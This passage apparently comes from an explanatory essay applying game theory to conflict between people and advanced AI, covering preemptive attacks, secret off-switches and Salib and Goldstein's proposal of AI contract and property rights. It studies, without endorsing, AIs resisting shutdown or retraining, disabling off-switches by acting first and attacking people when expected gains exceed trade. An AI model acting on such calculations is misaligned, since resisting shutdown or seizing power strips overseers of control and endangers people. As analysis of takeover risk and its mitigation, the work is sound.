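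If striking first gives only a 55% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50 each side gets from peace. But each side may still attack out of fear that the other will, as in the laboratory game where both players had a button. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning if both strike at once. Then a side does better by striking whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will strike.

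This makes secret preparations dangerous even when they are meant for defence. A company that quietly builds a way to switch off its AI may lead the AI to expect an attack. A working switch that the AI cannot disable lowers its chance of winning, so it has less reason to fight. But if the AI can disable the switch by acting first, it has a reason to act soon.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

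*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal way to make peace more attractive to AIs that match or exceed human abilities. Under present law, companies own their AIs and can shut them down or retrain them. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has a strong reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down quickly. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to destroy or permanently disable the other, even though the conflict leaves both much worse off.

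They argue that threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would not reliably help either, because people could not credibly promise to respect the right as AIs became more powerful, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, as corporations already can. An AI needs property rights to keep what it earns. It needs the right to sue because otherwise people could use threats to force it into bad bargains. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, such as voting, are probably unnecessary.

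A contract that banned war between people and AIs would not work, because if one side won a war, nobody would be left to sue it. Salib and Goldstein instead want to give AIs contract rights so that people and AIs can make many small bargains. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain benefits both sides, and a war would end all of them.

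Suppose an AI could gain 30 by attacking people now, after allowing for the risk of losing, and trade with them is worth 5 a year to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trade it would lose from next year onwards is worth 5 × 9 = 45, so it does not attack. People make a similar calculation about whether to shut it down. Both sides then have a reason to respect their contracts with each other, which makes contract rights more credible than a right to stay switched on would be on its own.

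The rights would also make ordinary penalties possible, because a court can fine an AI that owns something. According to *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), the law could then, for example, forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving their own minds.

However, trade could make an AI stronger. In Shulman's terms, trade raises both the value of cooperation and the AI's chance of winning a conflict. Suppose winning is worth 100 to an AI and losing is worth 0. Without rights, the AI values cooperation at 10 and has a 20% chance of winning, so it attacks, because attacking has an expected value of 20. With rights, it values cooperation at 40. If its new wealth raises its chance of winning to 30%, it cooperates. If its chance rises to 50%, it still attacks and is more likely to succeed than before.

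The most serious objection is that the deal lasts only until the stronger side can do without it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives fail once people have no meaningful comparative advantage left, but they expect that to take a long time, for the same reason as Thompson. But an AI that can seize people's land and energy may attack while their labour is still worth buying, because it compares what it gains from trade with what it could take. Laws would restrain the AI only while someone could enforce them.

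The prospect of that day can also cause conflict before it arrives. In the example with a gain of 30 from attacking, the AI needs to expect at least 11 more years of trade to keep the peace, because 10 more years are worth only about 29 to it. People who know this have a reason to shut the AI down earlier, while they still can. An AI that expects them to do so has a reason to attack earlier still. If nobody knows when people will stop being useful, peace may last longer, as it does in a repeated game with no known last round.
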